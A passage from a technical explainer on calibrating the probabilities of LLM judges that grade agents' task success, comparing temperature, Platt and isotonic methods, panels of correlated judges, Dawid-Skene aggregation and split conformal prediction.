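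Temperature scaling also works on many language-model judges. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked six open models whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of text, half of them harmful, and read the probabilities of the two answer tokens. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models were overconfident, some extremely. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Judges trained for a narrow job may need less correction. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small model trained to check answers against a reference. Its probabilities were already reasonable, and they became almost perfectly calibrated at T = 1.75.

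### What one number cannot fix

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which doesn't change their sign or their order. No probability crosses 0.5, so with the cut-off at 0.5 every verdict stays the same, and so do the judge's accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and leniency. AUROC also stays the same because it depends only on the order.

Temperature scaling can lower a judge's ECE without making its verdicts more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Hu's models, flagged 85% of the harmless texts both before and after a temperature of 9.0 cut its ECE from 0.368 to 0.118. Since half of the items were harmful, its error rates imply that a flag was right only about 52% of the time. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which rescaled yes/no answers about cause and effect, also points out that the temperature changes how sure the model appears but can't help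 where the model prefers the wrong answer.

### Adding a constant

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an earlier kind of classifier, adds a second number:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b))).

Here a corresponds to 1/T, and b shifts every run's log-odds by the same amount. Temperature scaling is the special case b = 0. As with T, you choose a and b to minimise log loss on labelled runs.

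Suppose a lenient judge gives a run a 0.65 probability of success, and the fit on labelled runs gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The log-odds of 0.65 are 0.619, so the corrected log-odds are 0.5 × 0.619 − 0.5 = −0.19, or a probability of 0.45. The correction changes this run from a pass to a failure, along with every other run whose stated probability is between 0.50 and 0.73.

Platt scaling keeps the runs in the same order as long as a is positive, so it has the same effect on verdicts as raising the cut-off on the original scale to 0.73. It will remove some wrong passes and create some wrong fails, but it can't improve how well the probability of success separates successful runs from failed ones. The AUROC of confidence in the verdict, however, can go up or down because some verdicts flip.

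I expect the constant to matter often for a judge of task success, because many judges lean clearly towards passing or failing. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) concludes that there is usually no reason to fit the temperature alone. The exception is a very small labelled sample, where fitting a second number adds noise.

The constant depends on the success rate of the labelled sample, so it can be wrong for an agent with a different success rate. If you fit it on runs of which half succeeded, then use the judge on an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the odds of success for any given score are nine times lower, even if the judge treats successes and failures exactly as before. A run with a corrected score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, then has actual odds of 1 to 1, a 50% chance of success. You can correct for this by adding ln(1/9)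 = −2.2 to the corrected log-odds, but you need at least a rough idea of the new agent's success rate. You need the same kind of adjustment if you deliberately over-sampled successes when choosing runs to label.

### Isotonic regression and binning

Temperature and Platt scaling both assume that the error has a simple shape. Two other methods assume less and need more labels.

Histogram binning sorts the labelled runs into bins by stated probability and replaces each probability with the share of runs in its bin that succeeded. If 60% of the labelled runs with stated probabilities between 0.8 and 0.9 succeeded, every new run in that range gets 0.60. A higher bin can get a lower value than the bin below it, so binning can reverse the order of runs.

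Isotonic regression fits the best step function from the judge's confidence to the success rate that never decreases. Suppose the judge gives ten runs a confidence of 0.6, ten runs 0.7 and ten runs 0.8, and the shares that succeed are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The success rate falls between the last two groups, so the method merges them and gives both 0.65. It can give two runs with different confidences the same value, but it never reverses their order.

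Khan and Misri compared all four methods. Their model, Laya, picks one of several listed answers to a question, such as the category of a support ticket, and doesn't judge task success. They used 1,065 synthetic questions labeled by a language model, sorted them into four groups by question type and number of options, and averaged ECE over the groups. The average was 0.143 before any correction.

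| Method | Labelled items per group needed to cut ECE by about a third | Average ECE using all the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling is nearly at its best when fitted on 10 items, and Platt scaling does better from about 40. These are minimums from clean, uniform data, and agents' runs are likely to need more. The study's results also show why it matters to test on runs that weren't used for fitting. Isotonic regression and binning both had an ECE of exactly 0 on the items used for fitting, but isotonic regression had 0.108 on held-out items in the same split.

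Results elsewhere are broadly similar. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a score for how trustworthy scientific claims are had an ECE of 0.111 on 484 held-out items. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060 and isotonic regression to 0.088. In the code-revision study, swapping Platt scaling for either flexible method changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Platt scaling looks like a sensible default unless you have several hundred labelled runs and can see a more complicated pattern in the reliability diagram.

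Isotonic regression always makes the average corrected score equal the average label on the runs used for fitting. People sometimes mistake this match for evidence that the correction worked. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct AI judges that scored diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did, and notes that the average gap afterwards was zero by construction.

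A near-zero average bias, even on new data, is weak evidence that a corrected judge is useful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) used workers' own ratings to correct AI judges' scores, which reduced the average bias to 0.003 or less on held-out tasks. But a constant that ignored the judge estimated the share of outputs workers would accept about as well as the corrected judge did. The same comparison is worth making on your own runs, using log loss.

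### When the judge gives only a stated confidence

All of these methods work on a confidence that the judge states in words or figures, after a little preparation.

If the judge stated its confidence in the verdict, the first step is to convert that confidence into a probability of success. The next step is to clip values of exactly 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, while Khan and Misri's code for Platt scaling uses 0.0001 and 0.9999.

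The choice of clipping limit affects the fitted temperature. Suppose a judge gives most runs 100%, and 80% of those succeed. Lowering the 100% to 0.80 takes a temperature of about 5.0 with the first limit and 6.6 with the second. Those runs get the same corrected probability with either limit, but a stated 0.90 becomes 0.61 with the first and 0.58 with the second. Khan and Misri found a larger effect when they fitted temperatures to rounded probabilities. The temperature for one group was 4.20, 2.84 or 2.25, depending on the value they substituted for zero, although ECE on held-out items hardly changed. A published temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the clipping limits.

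If token probabilities are available as well as stated confidence, both are worth trying. In Hu's tests, stated confidence had the lower ECE for all six models before correction. After temperature scaling, token probabilities had a lower ECE than the uncorrected stated confidence for five of the six, and they ranked errors better for every model. Hu didn't rescale the stated confidence, so the comparison slightly favors token probabilities. The models in these tests answered without reasoning first, whereas after long reasoning, token probabilities are often too close to 1 to leave much to rescale.

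In the extreme case, a judge gives 0.95 to every run. All the runs then have the same log-odds, so any correction gives them all the same new value and can't separate good runs from bad ones. If 40% of the runs succeed, the best possible value is 0.40. Platt scaling can reach it, but the judge then marks every run as a failure. Temperature scaling can't reach it, because it can't move a score from above 0.5 to below 0.5.

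Real judges come close to this. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled the stated and token confidence of their graders, 86% of the values were above 0.8. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tried Platt scaling on judges of web agents in VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites with images, and found no meaningful gain. Although only 47% of the runs had succeeded, the judges had put most of them at the top of the scale, and large clusters of runs with identical scores received identical corrected probabilities. Isotonic regression had the same problem. For such a judge, it is more useful to get more varied confidence values to begin with, for instance with a different prompt or better evidence.

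### RoboJev: a temperature fitted on robot runs

The closest test of temperature scaling on task success is RoboJev, a judge of robot attempts that Chen, an independent researcher, released in October 2026. Chen further trained an open vision-language model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. The judge reads the frames and the instruction but writes no explanation. The software takes the logits of the tokens "true" and "false" at the point where the answer would come, adds a small constant to each, divides by the temperature T, and converts the result to a probability of success.

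Chen searched temperatures from 0.25 to 5.20 in steps of 0.05 and kept 0.9, which gave the lowest log loss on validation data. The constants were about 0.0001, so this is in effect pure temperature scaling. A temperature below 1 means the trained model was slightly underconfident on the validation data. The correction is small, changing a confidence of 0.90 to 0.92.

| Test set | Runs | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
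|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot, held-out runs | 268 | 0.993 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Unseen labs and robots | 459 | 0.890 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Community videos with a clear outcome | 135 | 0.984 | 0.027 | 0.052 |

On the familiar robot, the judge's probabilities roughly match the actual success rates. In unseen labs, with the same temperature, its ECE is 0.148, more than four times as high, and its Brier score is nearly five times as high. An ECE that large on 459 runs can't be explained by chance. The judge's probabilities are still informative there, since always predicting the base rate of 57% would give a worse Brier score, about 0.24. But the judge also ranks runs less well than on the familiar robot, and no rescaling would fix that.

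In the unseen labs, runs succeeded more often than the judge's probabilities implied. Changing the temperature is the wrong way to correct this, because it moves high and low probabilities in opposite directions. Adding a positive constant would probably help, but Chen didn't fit one and suggests only that users check the judge on their own labelled runs before choosing a cut-off.

The exact figures may be unreliable for several reasons. Chen inspected the test sets while developing the model, which tends to make results look better than they would on fresh data. The runs on the familiar robot come from the same physical setting as some of the training data, although two of the eight tasks were new. One person labelled the community videos, and 65 of the 200 were too ambiguous to score. The unseen set covers eight domains, but one supplies 218 of the 459 runs, so 0.148 may be a poor guide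 to any particular lab.

About a fifth of the training records also carry labels from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Claude Opus 5.5 could veto. Chen compares RoboJev with these three models, among others, so the systems aren't independent, and RoboJev may have learned the other models' mistakes. This matters for claims about which judge is best, but much less for the gap between familiar and unfamiliar robots, which is too large for any of these problems to easily explain.

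### A separate correction for each domain

Temperature scaling assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones. Guo and his colleagues stated this assumption in 2017, and *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the ordinary method as a single-domain method. Judges of agents rarely stay in one domain, and the same judge may grade desktop tasks one month and phone tasks the next.

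Fitting one temperature to several pooled domains can make calibration worse than leaving the confidences unscaled. In Khan and Misri's data, the model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. The first group needed a temperature of 4.20 and the second 0.75. Applying a single temperature of 2.43 to all the questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. The original ECE was low only because the two errors partly cancelled.

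Separate temperatures fixed most of this, but they worked less well on new kinds of data than on random splits. When Khan and Misri fitted them on six of their seven datasets and tested on the seventh, average ECE was 0.099, compared with 0.073 on random splits, and ECE got worse on two of the seven. They also cite a model for sorting security alerts whose ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as the incoming data changed.

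The correction should be fitted and checked separately for each domain. Domains can differ in anything that could change the judge's errors, such as the benchmark, the robot and its cameras, the length of the runs, or the agent, if its failures look different. The correction also needs refitting when the judge model or prompt changes, or when several judges' probabilities are averaged.

To check an old correction in a new domain, one can label a random sample from that domain and draw a reliability diagram with the correction applied. If the points lie near the diagonal, the correction can stay as it is. If the confidences are too extreme at both ends, the temperature needs refitting. If the points lie mostly on one side of the diagonal, the constant needs fitting as well.

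The number of labelled runs limits how accurately you can correct the judge's confidence. With 50 runs, the standard error of b is usually at least 0.3, so a corrected probability of 0.50 could easily be off by 0.08. With 200 runs, the error is about 0.04. If you have only 20 or 30 labels in a domain, they may be enough to show that the old correction has failed badly, but not to fit a reliable new one. In that case, it is safer to use the judge's probabilities only to decide which runs to check first.

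## Combining several judges

Rescaling one judge's probabilities can't help it tell successes from failures, but adding a second judge might, if it detects things the first one misses. The simplest way to combine judges is to let them vote, and more elaborate methods merge their verdicts or probabilities. The gain from any of these methods depends mainly on whether the judges make their mistakes on different runs.

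### The case for panels

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for panels in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and votes independently of the others. Then the majority becomes more accurate as voters join, and approaches certainty. With three voters of accuracy a, the majority is right with probability

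a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 3a² − 2a³.

If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such voters, the figure rises to 90%. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Three independent voters with 45% accuracy have a majority that is right only 43% of the time.

For judges of task success, the condition must hold separately on successful and failed runs. On the hard subset of *OSReward*, 17 of the 27 judges caught fewer than half of the failures. A majority vote among such judges would catch even fewer if their errors were independent.

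*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test on language models. Three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) voted on whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the paper compares the result with GPT-4 judging alone. The table shows agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
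|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost seven to eight times less. However, it barely beat its best member, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse. GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The study is good evidence that a cheap panel can replace one expensive judge, but it only weakly suggests that voting itself adds much.

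### Rules for combining judges

Suppose three judges give a run success probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30. Four simple rules treat them differently:

| Rule | Result | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass, 2 to 1 | The judges are equally accurate and err independently |
| Average of probabilities | 0.62 | The judges' probabilities are on the same scale |
| Average of log-odds | 0.70 | The same, and very high or low probabilities deserve extra weight |
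| Sum of log-odds | 0.92 | Each judge is calibrated, the judges err independently, and half of all runs succeed |

Majority vote needs no probabilities or labels, but it ignores each judge's confidence. Averaging the judges' probabilities uses that information, but *Wisdom of Committees* (2020), a paper on combining image classifiers, warns that overconfident members can dominate an average and make the others useless. Averaging log-odds makes this worse. If one judge gives a success probability of 0.999 and two give 0.30, the average probability is 0.53 and averaging log-odds gives 0.85, although two of the three judges would fail the run.

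The sum of log-odds treats each judge as a separate piece of evidence. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) explains why this is the best rule for calibrated models whose outputs are independent given the true label: multiplying their probabilities is then correct, and adding log-odds is the same operation. If the overall success rate θ isn't one half, each judge has already counted it once, so the total for k judges should be

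sum of the judges' log-odds − (k − 1) × ln(θ / (1 − θ)).

When you have a labelled sample, you can weight each verdict by the judge's measured error rates. The sum starts at ln(θ / (1 − θ)). A pass adds ln(sensitivity / (1 − specificity)), and a fail adds ln((1 − sensitivity) / specificity). The judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so a pass adds 1.56 and a fail subtracts 2.77. Its fails are stronger evidence than its passes because it is lenient.

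If a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the weight simplifies to ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is its accuracy. One judge with 90% accuracy exactly balances two with 75%. A judge that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote. All these weights assume that the judges err independently and that their error rates on new runs match those in the labelled sample.

### Estimating error rates without labels

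Dawid-Skene estimation, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. For pass/fail verdicts it works like this:

1. Take the share of judges that passed a run as a first guess at its probability of success.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were labels, and estimate the overall success rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
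3. Use those estimates to recalculate each run's probability of success, with the weights given above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A judge that often disagrees with the others gets high estimated error rates and little weight. The votes alone don't determine which of the two groups of runs is the successful one, so the method needs an outside assumption. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the method to language-model judges, chooses the labelling that agrees better with the majority.

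Dawid-Skene also assumes that judges err independently given the true label, and it fails badly when they don't. Consider a panel with two copies of the judge in the running example, which make exactly the same errors, and a third judge that errs independently. Under the model's assumptions, two imperfect judges would sometimes disagree. The two copies never do, so the best fit gives each of them a sensitivity and specificity of 1. The method then estimates the agent's success rate at 50%, not 40%, and counts the third judge as wrong when it correctly disagrees with the copies.

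There are many reasons to doubt that language-model judges err independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts as sources of failures common to several judges.

The method also assumes that every run belongs to a definite class. *AGORA* (2026) proves that the method's error cannot fall below a certain level if the judges are instead rating something continuous, such as how much of a task the agent finished. A plain average can then be more accurate, however many runs there are.

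### The effective number of judges

A single number can summarise how much independent information a panel contains. Score each judge 1 on a run it gets wrong and 0 on a run it gets right. Suppose these error scores have variance v for every judge, and the average correlation between two judges' scores is ρ. The sum of k scores has variance

k × v + k(k − 1) × ρ × v,

so their average has variance

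(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent judges would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0 the effective number is k, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it for groups of people who tend to answer alike.

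To compute the correlation for two judges, you need their error rates e₁ and e₂ and the share w of runs that both get wrong:

ρ = (w − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had error rates of 0.29 and 0.25 on Windows Agent Arena, and the estimate from their kappa of w, the probability that both are wrong, was 0.185. The correlation between their errors is therefore about 0.57, so the two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges.

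The effective number describes how the panel's errors vary from run to run, not how accurate its members are. Three very inaccurate judges with unrelated errors still have an effective number of 3. Unlike kappa, the effective number requires true labels.

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 items from each of three text-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

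On MNLI, the average error correlation among the nine judges was 0.39, and the effective number of independent judges was 2.18, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. With only the first five judges, the effective number was 1.96. On the other two datasets, the effective numbers for all nine judges were 2.35 and 2.48.

The panel was right on 72.0% of MNLI items, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. To see what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli simulated votes that kept each judge's error rates on easy, medium and hard items but removed any other link between judges. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real judges were all wrong on 51 items, while the simulation predicted fewer than one such item.

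Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of these items instead of about 9%.

Better ways of combining the votes made little difference. The table includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

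| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid-Skene and accuracy weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulation. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

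Part of the correlation may come from the items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If 45 people chose one label and 40 chose another, a panel that picks the second isn't clearly wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. The simulation also measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so it could miss items that are easy for people but hard for every model.

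Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Changing the prompt wording or the sampling temperature left the effective number almost unchanged, and asking for written reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

One reason may be that good models fail on the same items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. If that continues, replacing a panel's judges with stronger models will make each judge more accurate but reduce the gain from voting.

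Adding many more judges doesn't get around this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three sources and got an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. They also found that the most accurate models don't make the best panel. Replacing one or two models in a panel of the top five or seven with models ranked 15th or lower raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the removed models largely duplicated the others. They chose and scored these swaps on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

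All of these are short text tasks. None involves a long record, screenshots or an agent that says it has finished, so the figure of two effective judges may not apply to task success.

### Panels that judge agents' runs

Evidence from agents' runs supports the same conclusion. The top three judges that Sun and colleagues tested on *OSReward* gained only about a point by voting. If three judges each had the best judge's accuracy of 89.7% and made errors independently, their majority would be right on 3 × 0.897² − 2 × 0.897³ = 97% of runs.

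The small gain means that the judges' errors overlap heavily. The vote is wrong only when at least two of the three judges are wrong. If that happens on about 9.3% of runs, those runs account for about 19 or more of the judges' combined total of about 31 errors per 100 runs. So at least 60% of the errors fell on runs that another judge also got wrong. If the errors were independent, that share would be about 20%.

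Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort by one setting improved its accuracy by a similar amount, from 89.5% to 90.4%, and cost less than adding two other judges.

Sun and colleagues also report that on 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. Voting doesn't identify which judge that is, and the 99% overstates how much combining judges could help. A judge that passes everything and one that fails everything would together score 100% on this measure, and real judges come close to that. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 99.8% of the successes and GPT-5.2 failed 92.2% of the failures, so at least one of the two was right on at least 95% of runs. That is little evidence that anyone could work out which of them to believe on a given run.

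A majority vote can also score below the best single model on tasks other than judging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

Using different prompts with one model adds even less variety than using different models. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* combined six judging methods, all using GPT-5-mini. The combination passed a run when at least three methods passed it. Its sensitivity was 93.3%, and 90.0% of its passes were correct. Those figures imply an accuracy of about 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for the best single method.

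Adjusting the number of votes required for a pass is a useful way to trade false passes against missed successes. Requiring five votes made 95.1% of the passes correct but cut sensitivity to 67.4%. That may suit someone choosing runs for training, but it would badly underestimate the agents' success rate, giving about 37% when the true rate was 53%.

The errors of two different models overlapped less in that study. At least four of five methods misjudged 48 runs with GPT-5-mini, mostly successes marked as failures, and 78 runs with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, nearly all failures marked as successes. Only 22 runs were in both groups. That is far more than the about four expected by chance, but it leaves many errors that the other model could correct. For a pair like this, weighting the verdicts by each judge's sensitivity and specificity makes more sense than equal votes, because a fail from the lenient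 judge and a pass from the strict one are the most informative verdicts.

Repeating a single judge is the weakest kind of panel. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into 300 simulated customer-support runs and added 100 clean ones. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge caught 85.7% of the faults in one pass, while the majority of three sampled verdicts caught 84.3% with three times as many calls. In 50 of the runs, the fault was a promise to the customer that nothing in the record supported. The single pass missed 82% of those and the vote missed 84%. Repetition can average out random errors, but it didn't help here because this judge rarely checked the reply to the customer.

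### Reasons to use a panel anyway

Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test because it assumes we know which member is best. Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels used to score the panel. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

Picking the best judge is hard with a small labelled sample. On 100 runs, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 3 points, while the top three judges on *OSReward* were 0.2 points apart. A panel is a reasonable choice when several judges look equally good and nobody knows which will do best on a new kind of task. If one judge is clearly ahead, adding weaker ones with equal votes will probably make results worse, as happened on SNLI.

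Another argument for panels is that models may favour their own work. In Verga and colleagues' study, models tended to get their most generous scores from themselves, and the panel's scores deviated from human ones more evenly. This bias may matter less for agents' runs. In the mobile benchmark, GPT-5-mini was no more lenient towards failed runs by its own family's agent than towards those by other agents, and Qwen was stricter towards its own family's.

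The strongest argument for combining several judges is that their votes can provide a useful measure of confidence even when they don't improve the verdict. On MNLI, voting barely improved accuracy, but the panel was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and only 63.1% of the others.

Li, in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, goes further and argues for keeping even weak judges if you have labels. This is sound in theory. A forecaster that knew exactly how every judge's votes relate to the truth could ignore a useless judge and reverse one that is usually wrong, which makes a judge with 30% accuracy as informative as one with 70%. An extra judge could therefore never increase the forecaster's expected loss.

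Li tested this on four sets of paired responses, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. On JudgeBench, the three most accurate judges were right on 80.3% of pairs, while the full panel of 38, weighted by accuracy, was right on 73.9%. The full panel's log loss was 1.22, much worse than the 0.69 from always giving a probability of 0.5. The rule adds up correlated votes as if they were independent, so it becomes extremely confident and is often wrong.

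Li then applied beta calibration, a method related to Platt scaling that can adjust high and low probabilities separately. This reversed the order: the full panel now had a lower log loss (0.016) than the top five judges (0.019). On RewardBench 2, the log loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five.

Those losses look too low to be right. With the cut-off at 0.5, every wrong answer adds at least ln 2 = 0.69 to the total, so a log loss of 0.016 requires an accuracy of at least 97.7%. Rescaling a single score seems unlikely to raise the panel's accuracy that far from 73.9%. Perhaps the correct response had the same code in every pair, so the correction could learn to predict that code regardless of the votes. Until someone checks this, the experiment is weak support for keeping every judge, though the theoretical argument still holds.

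The theory also assumes that you know the judges' error patterns. With 50 labelled runs and 30 judges, you would be estimating those patterns from very little data, so a small panel and a simple rule for combining verdicts are safer.

### Why averaged probabilities need recalibrating

Averaging the probabilities from several calibrated judges usually gives an uncalibrated result. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, and two calibrated judges with independent errors each give a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. When both give 0.8, the average is 0.8, but the odds of success are (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

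| Judges' probabilities | Share of runs | Average | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The average is underconfident because averaging gives no extra weight to agreement between two separate pieces of evidence. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 corrects it exactly by doubling the log-odds. If the judges were copies of each other, the average of 0.8 would already be right, and the same correction would make it overconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that, in general, the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident by an amount that grows with their disagreement.

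*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) concludes that if a panel averages calibrated judges and is more accurate than its typical member, the average needs recalibrating. Across all runs, the average can't be more confident in its verdicts than its members are on average. A calibrated judge's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if the members and their average were all calibrated, the panel couldn't be more accurate than its typical member.

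Real judges are often overconfident, and then averaging can help. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) averaged 30 image classifiers, which consistently lowered confidence but improved calibration only when the individual networks were overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, points out that the average can stay overconfident if the members are overconfident and too similar. Judges of task success are often both, so it is hard to predict whether their average will be overconfident or underconfident.

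The practical approach is to average the judges' probabilities, fit Platt scaling to the average on some labelled runs, and check it on others. Calibrating each judge first helps when one is much more confident than the rest, but it uses up labels, and the average still needs to be calibrated afterwards.

### Keeping only the runs on which judges agree

Someone building a training set doesn't need a verdict on every run, so they can discard runs on which the judges are divided. Sun and colleagues did this when training their own judge model. They varied both the judge and the number of screenshots it saw, and kept a run only if the votes were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented.

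Training on the resulting labels, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on difficult cases, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on *OSReward* from 76.7% to 86.1%. Most of the gain came from catching more failures, as the model's specificity rose from 0.60 to 0.86.

The filter can't remove errors that the judges share. In the running example, 3% of the labels that pass the filter are wrong if the two judges' errors are independent, and 14% are wrong if their errors are identical. A model trained on the labels in the second case would learn those mistakes, even though the labels look especially trustworthy.

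The filter also raises the success rate among the runs it keeps. If the judges' errors are independent, it removes 32% of the failures but only about 10% of the successes, because these lenient judges disagree mostly about failed runs. The success rate is then 47% among the remaining runs, compared with 40% across all the agent's runs, even if every label is correct.

A stricter alternative is to treat any disagreement as a fail. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database queries, accepting a query only when every judge approves it. Three independent judges like the one in the running example would have a combined specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.86. If they shared all their errors, the specificity would stay at 0.80.

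## Using conformal prediction to decide which verdicts to accept

Conformal prediction uses the labelled sample to choose the cut-off for accepting verdicts without checking them. If you picked cut-offs for the probability of success yourself, such as above 0.9 or below 0.1, they would be guesses, whether the probability came from one judge or a panel. For each new run, the method returns a prediction set of the outcomes it can't rule out, which may be success, failure, both or, occasionally, neither. If the set holds one outcome, you accept that verdict. Otherwise a person looks at the run.

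Unlike a confidence interval for the agent's success rate, a prediction set concerns a single run.

### Building a prediction set

The usual version is split conformal prediction. It needs labelled runs that played no part in training the judge, writing its prompt or rescaling its probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the general procedure. For a judge of task success, it goes like this:

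1. Choose α, the share of prediction sets that may miss the true outcome. With α = 0.1, the target is 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of sets contain the true outcome.
2. Score each labelled run as 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to its true label. If the judge gives a run a 0.92 chance of success, the score is 0.08 if the run succeeded and 0.92 if it failed.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
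4. For a new run, score both outcomes in the same way, and keep every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 labelled runs and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, an outcome stays in the set when the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.30.

| Judge's probability of success | Score if success | Score if failure | Prediction set | Next step |
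|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 | Success | Accept the pass |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Both | Send to a person |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Failure | Accept the fail |

This works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set contains the true outcome. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random samples of one agent's runs on one set of tasks meet this condition.

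The "n + 1" matters when labels are scarce. With 20 labelled runs, the formula for 90% coverage gives the 19th score as the threshold. Using the 90th percentile instead would give the 18th, and coverage would be 18/21, or 86%. The smallest usable sample is 9 labelled runs for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer runs, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, so every set has to contain both outcomes.

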